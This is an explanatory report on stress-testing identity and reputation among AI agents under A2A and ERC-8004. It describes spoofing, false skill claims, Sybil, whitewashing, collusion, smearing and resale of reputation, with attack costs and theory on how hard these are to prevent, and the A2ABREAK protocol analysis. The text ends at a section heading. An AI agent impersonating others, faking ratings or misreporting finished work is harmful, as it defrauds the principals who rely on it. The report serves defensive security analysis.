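# Stress-testing identity and reputation between AI agents

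## How agents identify and rate one another

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts for someone by calling software tools and exchanging messages. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Since 2025, shared rules called agent-to-agent protocols have let agents with different owners find one another, log in and hand over work, and newer payment systems let them pay for it. These agents often have to assess unfamiliar agents with no human watching. They need to establish the other agent's identity (whether it is what it appears to be) and its reputation (whether its past conduct makes it reasonable to trust).

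People faked identities and gamed reputations long before AI, but now programs do the checking. They rely on documents and scores that other programs publish, and they work so quickly and cheaply that phoning a reference is rarely practical.

### One purchase, four questions

Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent needs someone to check a month of supplier invoices against the orders. It finds several invoicing agents it has never dealt with, including one that uses the name of an accounting firm and offers to do the job for $20. The purchasing agent must choose one, send it the invoices and pay. A bad choice can cost the furniture maker more than the $20, because the invoices show what it pays its suppliers and a dishonest checker could approve an inflated invoice.

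The buyer first needs to know who holds the key. Digital identity relies on pairs of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If the invoicing agent signs a fresh random message, the purchasing agent learns only that it is dealing with whoever controls that private key. Anyone, including a swindler, can generate a key in a fraction of a second.

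To show which principal the agent acts for, somebody has to tie its key to the accounting firm. A certificate authority can tie the key to the firm's web domain, or a professional body might issue an attestation, which is a signed statement by a third party that some claim about the agent is true. Even if the agent does belong to the firm, the firm may have built a poor agent, such as one that misreads every second invoice.

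To check whether the other agent can do what it claims, the purchasing agent could send it a trial batch of invoices with a few planted errors, or rely on an independent examiner who has done so. Passing shows ability under test but not honesty, since an agent that is good at spotting inflated invoices is also well equipped to approve one for a bribe.

To learn how an agent has behaved before, the buyer depends on the reports of earlier customers, who may have been careless, bribed or invented. Even a truthful record belongs to an identifier (a name, a number, a key), and the people behind an identifier can change while the record stays the same. A good history is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle a job much larger than any in its record.

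Most of the systems below answer one of these four questions fairly well, but problems arise when a buyer assumes that answer also settles the other three.

### From Agent Card to finished task

The main agent-to-agent protocol is A2A (Agent2Agent). Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. It has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which says more than 150 organisations support it. By August 2026 the protocol had reached version 1.0.1. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, describes that version.

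An exchange starts with the Agent Card, a file in which an operator states its agent's name, skills, address and login method. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that takes on work to make a card available. A client can fetch the card from a fixed location on the agent's web domain, look it up in a registry or catalogue, or use one configured in advance. If the purchasing agent fetches the card from the accounting firm's own domain over an encrypted connection, the card at least came from that domain's server. If it gets the card from a catalogue, it has to rely on the checks the catalogue makes before listing a card.

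The operator writes everything on the card. The specification's sample card, for an imaginary route-planning agent, has a provider field with a company name and web address, and skill entries with a name, description, tags and example requests. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of version 1.0.0 of the specification, that these skill entries are all self-asserted. The invoicing agent's card can list "detects inflated invoices" even if the agent has never detected one.

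Next, the client can check the signature if the operator chose to sign the card. To sign a card, the operator removes the signature field and certain default values, then puts the rest into a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. The operator then signs those bytes with the private key. A short header gives the algorithm and an identifier for the key, and may also give a web address for the public key. The client prepares its own copy of the card in the same way, gets the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the card's content since it was signed. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's software kits contain functions for both signing and checking. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

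Whether a client can trust a valid signature depends on where it got the key. A swindler can write a card in the accounting firm's name, sign it with his own key and put the address of his own key file in the header. The signature will then verify. The check protects the purchasing agent only if the agent has a list of accepted keys or issuers from another source. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a blog post on the website of the software vendor API7, leaves it to the client's operator to supply this list and decide what happens when someone revokes a key. The post correctly concludes that a valid signature establishes who signed the card and that the content is intact, but doesn't prove that the agent is safe or reliable.

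The purchasing agent should then identify the seller by checking its server's TLS certificate, the kind a web browser checks before showing a page as secure. To identify itself, the purchasing agent reads on the card which login methods the seller accepts. These can be an API key (a long password for programs), OAuth 2.0 or OpenID Connect (systems in which a separate service issues temporary tokens), or the purchasing agent's own certificate. The agent obtains the credential outside A2A and attaches it to every request. The server must authenticate each request, but its developer decides what the caller may do.

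All of this happens at the transport layer, the connection that carries the messages, and the messages contain no proof of identity. That works well enough between two parties, but in a delegation chain, where each agent passes a task to the next, authentication covers only one hop at a time. If the invoicing agent subcontracts currency conversion to a third agent, the third agent sees the invoicing agent's login but no verified information about the furniture maker. Lotfi and colleagues found this gap and several others in the text.

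The purchasing agent now sends a message with the invoices attached. The invoicing agent either replies directly or opens a task, a record with its own identifier and a status such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". The task may pause repeatedly while the invoicing agent asks for more information or further authorisation. The invoicing agent returns the results at the end. In A2A, the client never sees the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools, a principle the designers call opaque execution. This protects trade secrets and lets very different systems work together. It also means that the status "completed" is the invoicing agent's report on its own work.

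Of the four questions, A2A covers the one about keys decently and, if the buyer already knows which domain belongs to the accounting firm, the one about the principal fairly well. It carries claims about skill, but it provides nothing about past behaviour and was not designed to.

Three other standards often appear beside A2A. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to its tools and data. It may link the invoicing agent to its ledger software, but it does not help a stranger judge that agent. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name whose holder can use a key to prove control of it, without a central registrar. A verifiable credential is a signed attestation in a standard format, which AGNTCY uses as an "agent badge" that others can check.

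### ERC-8004, a registry open to anyone

ERC-8004 deals with agents' past behaviour. It is a standard for Ethereum, the blockchain on which much of the trade in digital tokens takes place. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it, and it can also run small programs called contracts. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 as an extension of A2A. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The standard's contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

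The design has three registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployed versions, which differ a good deal from the standard's first draft.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token of the type used to trade digital art. The token points to a registration file stored elsewhere, which lists the agent's name, description and contact points, including the address of its A2A card. Anyone can register, and the pointer may be empty at first. Owners can sell or give away the token. When they do, the contract clears the agent's payment address so that the old owner stops receiving payments. The ratings stay because they are attached to the agent's number rather than its owner.

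The registry also does not check that an agent's contact details belong to it. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, where the first draft was debated, one participant pointed out that a malicious actor could register a non-existent agent under the forum's own domain name, and the contract could not detect it. Someone would have to look at the website to see that no such agent existed there. De Rossi and colleagues had deliberately left that check to users, because a contract cannot read a website by itself and they did not want to depend on an outside service to do it.

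Customers leave ratings in the reputation registry, each consisting of a number, a count of decimal places, two free-form tags that describe what the number measures, and optional links to further evidence. A value of 9975 with two decimal places means 99.75. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* explains that this flexibility is intentional. According to the website RNWY, a rating can hold values such as scores, percentages, response times and dollar amounts. A "99.75" might therefore be a mark out of 100 from one customer and a response time in milliseconds from another, so a buyer could learn nothing from their average.

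Who may rate? Any blockchain address may, except those of the agent's owner and of the operators whom the owner has authorised. In the notation of Xiong and colleagues, a client *c* may rate agent *a* only if

*c* ∉ {owner(*a*)} ∪ operators(*a*).

The rule bars only addresses, and a person can open any number of them. Raters also don't have to prove they bought anything, because the proof-of-payment field in the evidence file is optional. A rater can later revoke a rating, which flags it but doesn't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply to a rating.

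Earlier versions were stricter about who could rate an agent. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to give feedback. A later text on Ethereum's site kept this requirement as a signed permission with an expiry date and a limit on the number of ratings. The rating function on the live contracts, as Quicknode documents it, has no field for such a permission. Requiring permission keeps out strangers who want to smear the agent, but it also lets a dishonest seller choose its reviewers by signing permissions for friends and refusing them to customers it means to cheat. Without the requirement, cheated customers can leave ratings, but so can everyone else. According to the text on Ethereum's site, the signed permission only partly reduces spam, and Sybil attacks (one party posing as many) remain possible.

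The validation registry is meant to cover agents' skill. An agent asks a validator to check a piece of its work, and the verdict goes on the public record. The validator might rerun the job with a deposit at stake, supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, or rely on a sealed part of a processor that attests to the program it ran. In the text on Ethereum's site, the agent's own side requests the check and names the validator, so a buyer would have to find out who the validator is. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on any of the three chains up to 13 May 2026.

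ERC-8004 does not handle payment, for which agents can use a separate system such as x402, which settles a bill during an ordinary web request. It sets no penalties for validators who lie. Most importantly, it does not decide which reviewers to believe. The earlier text provides a function that computes a simple average, with a comment warning that results are open to Sybil attacks and spam unless the reader filters by reviewer. Its drafters expected other companies to build scoring systems to do this filtering. They also acknowledged that the registry cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless. ERC-8004 is in effect a shared, lasting record. Whether a reputation score, a number computed from past ratings to predict conduct, means anything depends on who writes to that record and who reads it.

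### The attacks

Seven kinds of cheating recur in work on agent identity and reputation. The examples all use the invoicing market.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Presents itself as another agent, owner or organisation | A swindler publishes a card in the accounting firm's name and collects the $20 |
| False skill claims | Advertises abilities that the agent lacks | The card lists fraud detection, but the agent answers "no errors" to every batch |
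| Sybil attack | Poses as many parties to gain influence | One operator opens 200 addresses, which look like 200 customers |
| Whitewashing | Drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one | After 30 complaints the agent registers again and gets a clean number |
| Praise by colluders | Arranges with other parties to exchange high ratings | Two invoicing firms give each other top marks every week for work that neither has done |
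| Smearing of rivals | Posts false low ratings of a competitor | An operator gives the accounting firm's agent 50 zeros |
| Sale of a well-rated identity | Passes a good record to a buyer who did not earn it | A trusted agent's owner sells the token, and the new owner takes fees and delivers nothing |

These attacks overlap in practice. A Sybil attack is usually a means to something else, since the 200 addresses are useful only when they praise or smear somebody. The distinction between Sybils and colluders still matters because they need different remedies. Strictly enforcing one account per person would stop the 200 addresses, but not two real firms that praise each other.

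Whitewashing limits how much a bad record can hurt a cheating agent, because the agent will replace its identity once a new one would be worth more. A market can respond by treating newcomers with suspicion, but that also puts every honest newcomer at a disadvantage.

### What a stress test must specify

In a stress test, a specified adversary with specified powers and a specified budget tries to make a mechanism fail. The claim that a rating system "resists manipulation" has no definite meaning unless the reader knows who is attempting the manipulation and with what budget.

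Lotfi and colleagues give a good model of how to specify an attacker's powers and knowledge. Their attacker has read the whole A2A specification, has logged in properly, and can act as a client, a server or an intermediary. It sends only messages that the rules allow and cannot break standard cryptography. They assume that every optional safeguard, including card signing, is switched on, so that no finding can be blamed on a careless set-up. They define a vulnerability just as precisely, as a sequence of steps that violates a security goal set by the specification and that no rule in the text, mandatory or recommended, would prevent.

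That is nearly enough for a study of a protocol's wording, but tests of reputation also need to give the attacker a budget, because an attacker with enough money can buy real services and earn real praise. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation under ERC-8004 at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, so on Base the fee from a single $20 job would cover that cost more than 7,000 times. Ten fake accounts would be far too few for a test of such a market, but might be too many for a test of a registry that charged $500 per identity and checked passports.

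An attacker's knowledge of the defence can change a test result just as much. A defence that catches cheats who don't know about it may fail against an adaptive attacker, a test adversary who knows the defence and changes tactics to beat it. For example, if a filter flags addresses that post 20 ratings in an hour, an attacker who knows the threshold will post 19 to avoid being flagged.

The test should define failure as an outcome the buyer cares about. In the invoicing market, failure could mean that the purchasing agent hires the swindler for more than 1% of purchases, or that the furniture maker loses more than a set sum in a month. A change in an agent's average score is easier to measure, but it does no harm until it changes a decision.

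Last, a test has to count the harm to honest users, which is the most easily overlooked measure. A purchasing agent that refuses every seller with no history is safe from newly created identities, but it also excludes every honest newcomer. Milder defences have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a market has 1,000 honest invoicing agents and 10 fakes, and a filter catches 9 of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the honest agents. Its designer could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, but the filter would also shut out 50 honest businesses. Whether that is justified depends on how much the 9 fakes would have stolen.

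## What can be proved about fake identities and rating scores

Some questions about fake identities can be answered from the rules of the mechanism, without an experiment. A theorist specifies what an attacker can do and works out the best result the attacker can get. Unlike an experiment, the proof covers every attack within those powers, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but only in markets that fit the theorist's assumptions. Much of the theory dates from the early 2000s, when people were building file-sharing networks and auction sites where strangers met under names they could invent for free. It applies to AI agents with few changes.

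### One operator, many names

Suppose the purchasing agent doesn't trust any single invoice checker, so it sends the same batch to three of them and accepts the majority answer. If one operator runs all three, the furniture maker has paid $60 for a single operator's opinion. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked when a computer on a network can be sure that two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties.

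His model deliberately favors the defender, since a defender who loses under these conditions will also lose on the real internet. Every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and standard cryptography is secure. A participant can use a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its public key as its name, so nobody can steal a name. The model leaves open only how many keys each party holds.

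A participant can learn about strangers from a trusted authority, from its own tests or from other strangers. Douceur assumes there is no trusted authority and works out what a participant can learn from the other two sources.

Two strangers can prove by a test that they are separate participants only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. For instance, each might have one minute to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer the full minute. Someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as ρ participants. The tester also has to challenge everyone at the same time. Otherwise, a single computer can solve one puzzle, take a new name and solve the next, indefinitely. Storage tests are a partial exception to this requirement, because the tester can require a large file to be stored for each name and keep requesting excerpts from it.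 But such a test permanently occupies most of everyone's disk.

A system that accepts a newcomer once *q* existing members vouch for it has another weakness. A group of *q* attackers, or a smaller group with enough computers to pass as *q*, can vouch for as many invented members as it wants. Even a lone attacker with the weakest permitted computer can get multiple names accepted if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the attacker can show a different name to each batch of ten in turn and get 100 names accepted.

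Without an authority, the defender needs all participants to have nearly the same resources and to test all names at the same time. The defender must also require more vouchers for each name than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur judged that a large system can neither assume these conditions nor create them.

Agents on rented computers break all three assumptions. Resources are far from equal when anyone can hire a thousand servers for an hour. If a server costs 10 cents an hour and the test takes an hour, a thousand names cost $100. Agents can't all be tested simultaneously in a market that they join at any time of day, and a reputation has to last for months after the test. The assumption about vouchers fails because nobody knows how many bad participants there are, and each of them can add more. The assumptions that cryptography works and messages arrive still hold,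 but they help least because they protect names from theft without preventing anyone from inventing new ones.

Douceur calls the proofs of the lemmas nearly trivial. The paper's conclusion depends mainly on his judgement that the three conditions are unrealistic, and for agents that judgement looks even safer than it did in 2002. The first lemma is somewhat reassuring, though, because it implies that each fake identity has a price. A name that costs $5 to fake may be good enough for a market where no fraud earns more than $1.

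*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says Douceur proved that only certification by a trusted authority can eliminate Sybils altogether, but that he gives no method for the authority to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. The authority is sometimes easy to miss. Douceur mentions a storage system that named each machine partly by its internet address, and so depended on ICANN, which oversees address allocation. A2A similarly relies on web domains, which don't limit each party to one identity, since a swindler can register 200 of them.

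### Why free names make newcomers suspect

A whitewasher needs only one name at a time, so even a market without many fake identities has to deal with whitewashing. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much free names harm a community where everyone can see an accurate record of each name's past behavior.

In each round of the model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Every round, a fixed share of the members, α, leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives.

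If names were permanent, a simple rule would keep nearly everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. The rule fails when members can change names freely, because a member can cheat, earn 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round as a trusted newcomer. The community could instead have everyone permanently stop cooperating after a single betrayal. In theory this works as long as nobody makes a mistake, but in a large community somebody will soon cheat by accident or out of malice, and cooperation will end.

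The workable alternative is to make being a newcomer unpleasant. Under the convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it. Their formulas give the amount. Take α = 0.1 and a large community where mistakes are rare. Cheating a cooperator brings 1 extra. The cheat has a 90% chance of still being around in the next round, so a newcomer's first round must be worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11, less than a veteran's to cancel the gain. Veterans create that gap by cheating newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff in the community then falls from 1 to

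1 − α/(2 − α) ≈ 0.95.

Newcomers bear the 5% loss, and on these numbers they can expect to end their first round with a small net loss.

Friedman and Resnick then proved that no other stable convention does noticeably better, provided that the community is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. Any convention that deters whitewashing has to keep the gap between veterans and newcomers, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to move value from newcomers to veterans. In the invoicing market, the dues might be low introductory prices or unpaid trial jobs. If a stress test finds that a defence hurts honest newcomers, the defence is not necessarily badly designed, because some of that harm is unavoidable when names are free.

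An entry fee replaces the dues with a payment, and newcomers who have paid can be trusted from the first day. But the same fee matters less to wealthy members than to poor ones, and in Friedman and Resnick's example it matters a hundredth as much. At α = 0.1 a member can expect to earn at most 10 over a lifetime, so no poor member will pay more than 10 to join. A fee below 100 won't deter a wealthy member who can gain 1 by cheating. No single fee can therefore keep the wealthy honest and still let the poor join. Returning the fees to members doesn't solve this either, because it pays people to stay after they have lost interest.

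The other remedy is a once-only identifier. An intermediary certifies one special name per person in each community. It uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the name without seeing it, so it knows that the person has a name but not which one. People can still join under ordinary names, but everyone distrusts those, so using the special name amounts to a promise to keep it. Cooperation returns to its full level, rich and poor can both take part, and nobody has to reveal who they are.

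However, the intermediary must be able to tell that each applicant is a different person, so it is the authority that Douceur had found necessary. Agents add a further difficulty because one principal, such as an accounting firm, may have good reason to run fifty of them. The once-only name would then have to belong to the firm, and a complaint against one agent would have to count against the other forty-nine.

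### Scores that treat everyone alike

Friedman and Resnick assumed an accurate record and did not consider false reports. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, dropped that assumption. They modeled a reputation system as a graph, with a point for each participant and a weighted arrow for each rating or completed job, and asked what an attacker gains by adding its own points and arrows.

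*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) summarises two versions of "sybilproof". A scoring method is value sybilproof if no fake identity can get a higher score than the attacker had without fakes. It is rank sybilproof if no fake identity can rank above a participant who ranked above the attacker before the fakes were added.

Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric score has the property. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows, so that swapping two participants' names merely swaps their scores. A plain average of ratings is symmetric, and so is a count of customers. (A system that gives everyone the same score is immune to fakes, but it is also useless, so the theorem sets it aside.)

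A copying argument explains why. Suppose the accounting firm's agent has the top score in the invoicing market, 95, and the swindler has 60. The swindler registers a fake for every participant in the market and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the real participants do. One of the fakes is then a double of the accounting firm's agent, with the same pattern of ratings around it. A symmetric score depends only on that pattern, so the double and the original get the same score. If the score is an average, both get 95, well above the 60 the swindler had without the fakes. A designer could make all scores shrink as the market grows, but the double would still tie with the original, and a purchasing agent could not use the scores to choose between them.

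A program can copy an entire market by running a loop. The attack also works against sophisticated formulas. PageRank, the method that made Google's search engine famous, scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it. *MeritRank* (2022) lists PageRank among the global scores that do not tolerate Sybils.

The solution is to give up symmetry and compute scores from one observer's point of view. The purchasing agent starts from the agents it already trusts and follows their links outward. The replica market then doesn't help the swindler, because no link leads into it from any agent the purchasing agent knows. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls full personalisation of this kind a necessary condition for a sybilproof system.

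Making a score personal to each buyer is not enough to stop fake identities from inflating it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for rating sellers by their payment records, gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a buyer scores a candidate seller by counting how many customers of the providers it already uses have also paid the candidate. An attacker can open *n* accounts, have each make a tiny payment to one of those providers and another to the attacker itself, and gain *n* points for little more than 2*n* transaction fees.

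### EigenTrust and its trusted few

EigenTrust, a well-known method from the file-sharing era, gives each member one score for the whole network but breaks the symmetry by naming some members whom everyone trusts from the start. Each member divides one unit of trust among the others according to how well they have served it. A member's score is the sum of the trust it receives, with each share weighted by the giver's score. Because this definition is circular, a computer finds the scores by repeatedly passing trust between members until the amounts settle.

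An example with four members shows why the trusted few are needed. A gives 90% of its trust to B and, by mistake, 10% to X. B gives all its trust to A. X and Y belong to one swindler and give all their trust to each other. In each round, a tenth of A's trust passes to X and none of it comes back, so X and Y eventually hold all the trust in the network.

EigenTrust prevents this by taking a share of everyone's trust each round and giving it to the pre-trusted members. If the share is 20% and A is the only pre-trusted member, the amounts settle at about 47% for A, 34% for B and 19% for X and Y together. If the swindler adds a thousand more fakes that pass trust among themselves, the group's total stays at 19%, because the group still receives the same amount of trust from outside and still gives up 20% of what it holds each round.

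But this score is not sybilproof. If X had no accomplice and rated nobody, EigenTrust would return X's trust to A, leaving X with about 4%. Adding one fake identity, Y, raises X's score to more than 10%, because trust that would have returned to A now circulates between X and Y. Stannat and colleagues report a similar weakness in personalised PageRank, which an attacker can exploit with one fake identity if the two link very heavily to each other.

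Somebody also has to choose the pre-trusted members, so Stannat and colleagues do not regard EigenTrust as fully distributed. A file-sharing network could start with its founders and their friends, but it's less obvious whom a market of competing firms would accept. If A in the example were bribed, the formula would pass A's trust to whichever members the briber chose.

### The flow bound

The strongest guarantee comes from treating trust like water in pipes. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity, the amount of trust the first places in the second. The purchasing agent's score for a stranger is the maximum flow, the largest amount of trust that can flow from the purchasing agent to the stranger without exceeding any link's capacity.

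Suppose the purchasing agent trusts a logistics agent with up to 10 units and a translation agent with up to 4. The logistics agent trusts one member of the swindler's group with 5 units, and the translation agent trusts another member with 3. Inside the group, a thousand fake identities trust one another with a million units each. How much of the purchasing agent's trust can reach any one of these fakes?

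Everything that arrives at a fake has to cross from the honest side into the group at some point, and only two links cross. If *S* is the swindler's group and *c*(*u*, *v*) is the capacity of the link from *u* to *v*, then for every fake *s* in *S*

flow to *s* ≤ sum of *c*(*u*, *v*) over all links from outside *S* into *S* = 5 + 3 = 8.

The formula includes neither the number of fakes nor the millions. The actual flow can be lower than the bound. If the purchasing agent trusted the translation agent with only 2 units, at most 5 + 2 = 7 units could get through.

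The same reasoning shows why maximum flow is value sybilproof. If the swindler operated as a single agent, both links would lead to that agent and it would score the full 8. No identity would score more than 8 even if the swindler split into a thousand.

But a thousand fakes may have a higher combined score than the attacker would have alone. Each fake can show a score of 8, because the purchasing agent computes each score separately and counts the same capacity each time. If it gives every stranger an advance equal to the stranger's score, it could lose 8,000. Stannat and colleagues call an attack strongly beneficial if the ratio of the fakes' combined score to the attacker's score as one agent can grow without limit. Maximum flow allows such attacks, since a thousand fakes have 8,000 between them and the single agent would have 8. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a payment limit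 built on the flow bound, fixes this by reserving capacity along the route of each payment, so the limit of 8 applies to all outstanding payments together.

Researchers have disagreed about how to count what an attacker gains. In 2011 Seuken and Parkes proved that an attacker could extract unlimited work from any system that met three reasonable-sounding requirements: scores don't depend on names, inactive members don't affect them, and a reported contribution earns some credit if a chain of contributions leads back to the observer. In their proof the attacker does one honest job and then invents helpers who claim to have worked for it. Stannat and colleagues objected that the proof counted the attacker's own work on the honest job as zero. They showed that when this work is included, the result no longer holds in its original form, and some systems can force an attacker who wants unlimited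 work to contribute unlimited work as well.

Agents can easily inflate capacities they declare themselves, so Ramji and colleagues base capacities on money already spent. A route in their graph runs from the buyer to a provider it has paid, then to another customer of that provider, and then to a candidate that customer has also paid. Each link's capacity is the amount paid between the two agents it connects. If the purchasing agent has paid $6 to the logistics agent and $4 to the translation agent, no stranger can score above 10. A swindler can invent satisfied customers, but the flow through each one can't exceed what it has paid to the logistics or translation agent. That money goes to an honest business, so the swindler doesn't get it back.

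Under this arrangement, several good candidates may all reach 10, and the buyer then has no way to rank them. A swindler also needn't pay separately for each victim. Ten dollars spent with a popular logistics agent counts for every buyer who uses that agent, so an attack on many buyers may cost much less per victim than the bound for a single buyer suggests.

### Averages, medians and the breakdown point

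After a buyer decides whose ratings to count, it has to combine them. Most rating systems take the mean, and simple algebra shows how easily false ratings move it.

Suppose an agent has *n* honest ratings with mean *m*, and an attacker wants the mean to be *t*. The honest ratings add up to *nm*. After one more rating, *x*, the mean is (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). Setting that equal to *t* gives

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

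With four ratings, a mean of 80 and a target of 90, *x* is 450 − 320 = 130. If the system accepts a rating of 130, one false rating is enough to reach the target. With more honest ratings, one false rating can still be enough, but it has to be larger. The ERC-8004 contract accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so its limits don't prevent this. Xiong and colleagues apply the formula to the most-rated agent they found, which had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean down to zero.

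An obvious fix is a ceiling, *V*, on each rating. Now the attacker needs *k* ratings of *V*, and the mean becomes (*nm* + *kV*)/(*n* + *k*). For that to reach *t*,

*k* ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*V* − *t*), rounded up to a whole number.

In the same example with a ceiling of 100, *k* is 4 × 10/10 = 4, which gives an average of (320 + 400)/8 = 90. To reach 95 the attacker would need 12 false ratings, and to reach 99 it would need 76. An agent with 400 honest ratings instead of four would need 400 false ones to get from 80 to 90, but these would cost only about a dollar at the roughly quarter of a cent per rating that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base.

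Statisticians measure this kind of fragility by the breakdown point, the smallest share of false ratings that can move a score to any value the attacker wants. If ratings have no limits, one false rating among *n* honest ones can do this to a mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The breakdown point of the median, the middle value of the sorted ratings, is about one half. Xiong and colleagues recommend either the median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the ratings from each end before averaging and so withstands false ratings up to about that share.

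The median resists extreme values better than the mean. Suppose four honest ratings are 75, 78, 82 and 85, so that the mean and median are both 80. Adding a false rating of 130 raises the mean to 90 but the median only to 82, and the median would still be 82 if the false rating were a billion.

With a ceiling in place, though, the comparison is less flattering to the median.

| False ratings of 100 added | Mean | Median |
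|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 84 | 82 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 88.6 | 85 |
| 4 | 90 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 91.1 | 100 |

The median moves less than the mean as long as honest raters are in the majority. At four false ratings, there are as many false ratings as honest ones, and both scores have reached the target of 90. With a fifth, the middle rating is a fake, so the median jumps to 100 while the mean rises only to 91. An attacker who can outnumber the honest raters should therefore prefer a market that uses medians.

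Fake raters can usually outnumber honest ones easily, because many agents have only a few ratings and new names cost almost nothing. Limiting each name to one vote doesn't help, because one attacker can hold many names, as Douceur showed. Taking the median rating protects a score only when liars are a minority, and in an open registry there is no way to tell whether they are. The median becomes useful again if the buyer first narrows the raters to a group that is hard to flood with fake names, such as customers linked to the buyer through its own past payments.

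### What has to be checked outside the proofs

The flow bound of 8 follows from the 5 and the 3, which were both assumed. If the logistics agent had been careless, or had believed a persuasive Agent Card, it might have extended 5,000 instead of 5, and the theorem would have capped the loss at 5,003. Experiments are needed to find out how freely language-model agents extend trust to strangers.

Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. This assumption fails the first time the purchasing agent hires the swindler for a $20 job, even if the work is fine. The swindler then controls a provider the buyer has used, and can invent customers for it by moving money between its own accounts and paying the transaction fees. It can also use the buyer's $20 payment to pass up to 20 units of trust to any other identity it wants to promote. Zhang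 and colleagues need a similar assumption, that the agents who seed their trust network are honest.

Friedman and Resnick's dues work because whoever misbehaves has to start again. Where ratings pass to whoever buys the identity, as in ERC-8004, an operator leaving the market can sell a good reputation instead of protecting it. Friedman and Resnick also assume an accurate public record, which ERC-8004's unverified ratings don't provide.

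Cheng and Friedman's results concern a fixed graph of who has rated whom. In a live market, an invoicing agent can check small batches honestly for six months, under one name and for real customers, and then approve a single inflated invoice for more than it has ever earned. A sybilproof score would give no warning of this, because the agent used no fake identities.

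## What analysis of the protocol texts finds

Theorems about reputation assume that identities are already established. Among agents, a protocol establishes them, and programmers write their code from the protocol's text. If the text leaves out a check, every program that follows it exactly leaves out the check too. An attacker can therefore look for weaknesses by reading the text alone.

Ordinary security testing cannot find faults in a specification, because it looks for places where a program departs from that specification. These faults are also slow to repair. A2A has software kits in six languages, and Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide, that the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification was final.

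In internet standards, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. Lotfi and colleagues observe that A2A specifies critical security controls with SHOULD or MAY. They use A2ABREAK, their method for analysing the protocol text, to examine what an attacker could still do if everyone followed the recommendations and implemented the options.

### From 929 statements to 76 transitions

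A2ABREAK turns the specification into a model that a program can search. Language models do most of the reading, and people check the output between stages.

In the first stage, one pass collects structure, such as data types and the states a task can be in. A separate pass collects every sentence with a requirement keyword and rewrites it as a rule with a starting state, a condition, a trigger and a resulting state. The pipeline merges the two lists and checks each entry against the original text, since a language model can easily invent a plausible condition. For A2A, this left 929 statements.

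Only 283 of them described a change from one state to another. Most of the rest specified which fields a record must contain. The second stage used the 283 to build a finite-state machine, a map of every situation the protocol allows and every step that leads from one to the next. For example, "Task working" is a state, and a transition leads from it to a paused state when the agent asks for more information. The pipeline built a machine for each of six phases, from discovery to termination, then joined them and removed duplicates. The result has 37 states and 76 transitions.

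The third stage searches this map for possible flaws, such as a sensitive step without a permission check, and identifies the missing mechanism that would have prevented each one. The pipeline then tries to refute each candidate. It checks that every step exists on the map, that a party obeying all the rules could take it, that no rule, however weak, forbids it, and that the "missing" mechanism isn't in another section. Three authors reviewed the remaining candidates by hand, spending about 15 minutes on each candidate.

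The search considers only cases where everyone, including the attacker, fully complies with the protocol, so it excludes easy findings. For example, a client that skips signature checks is in real danger, but that doesn't count as a flaw here because a compliant client would check signatures. An operator can't remove the remaining flaws by changing a setting.

### Eleven flaws and four false alarms

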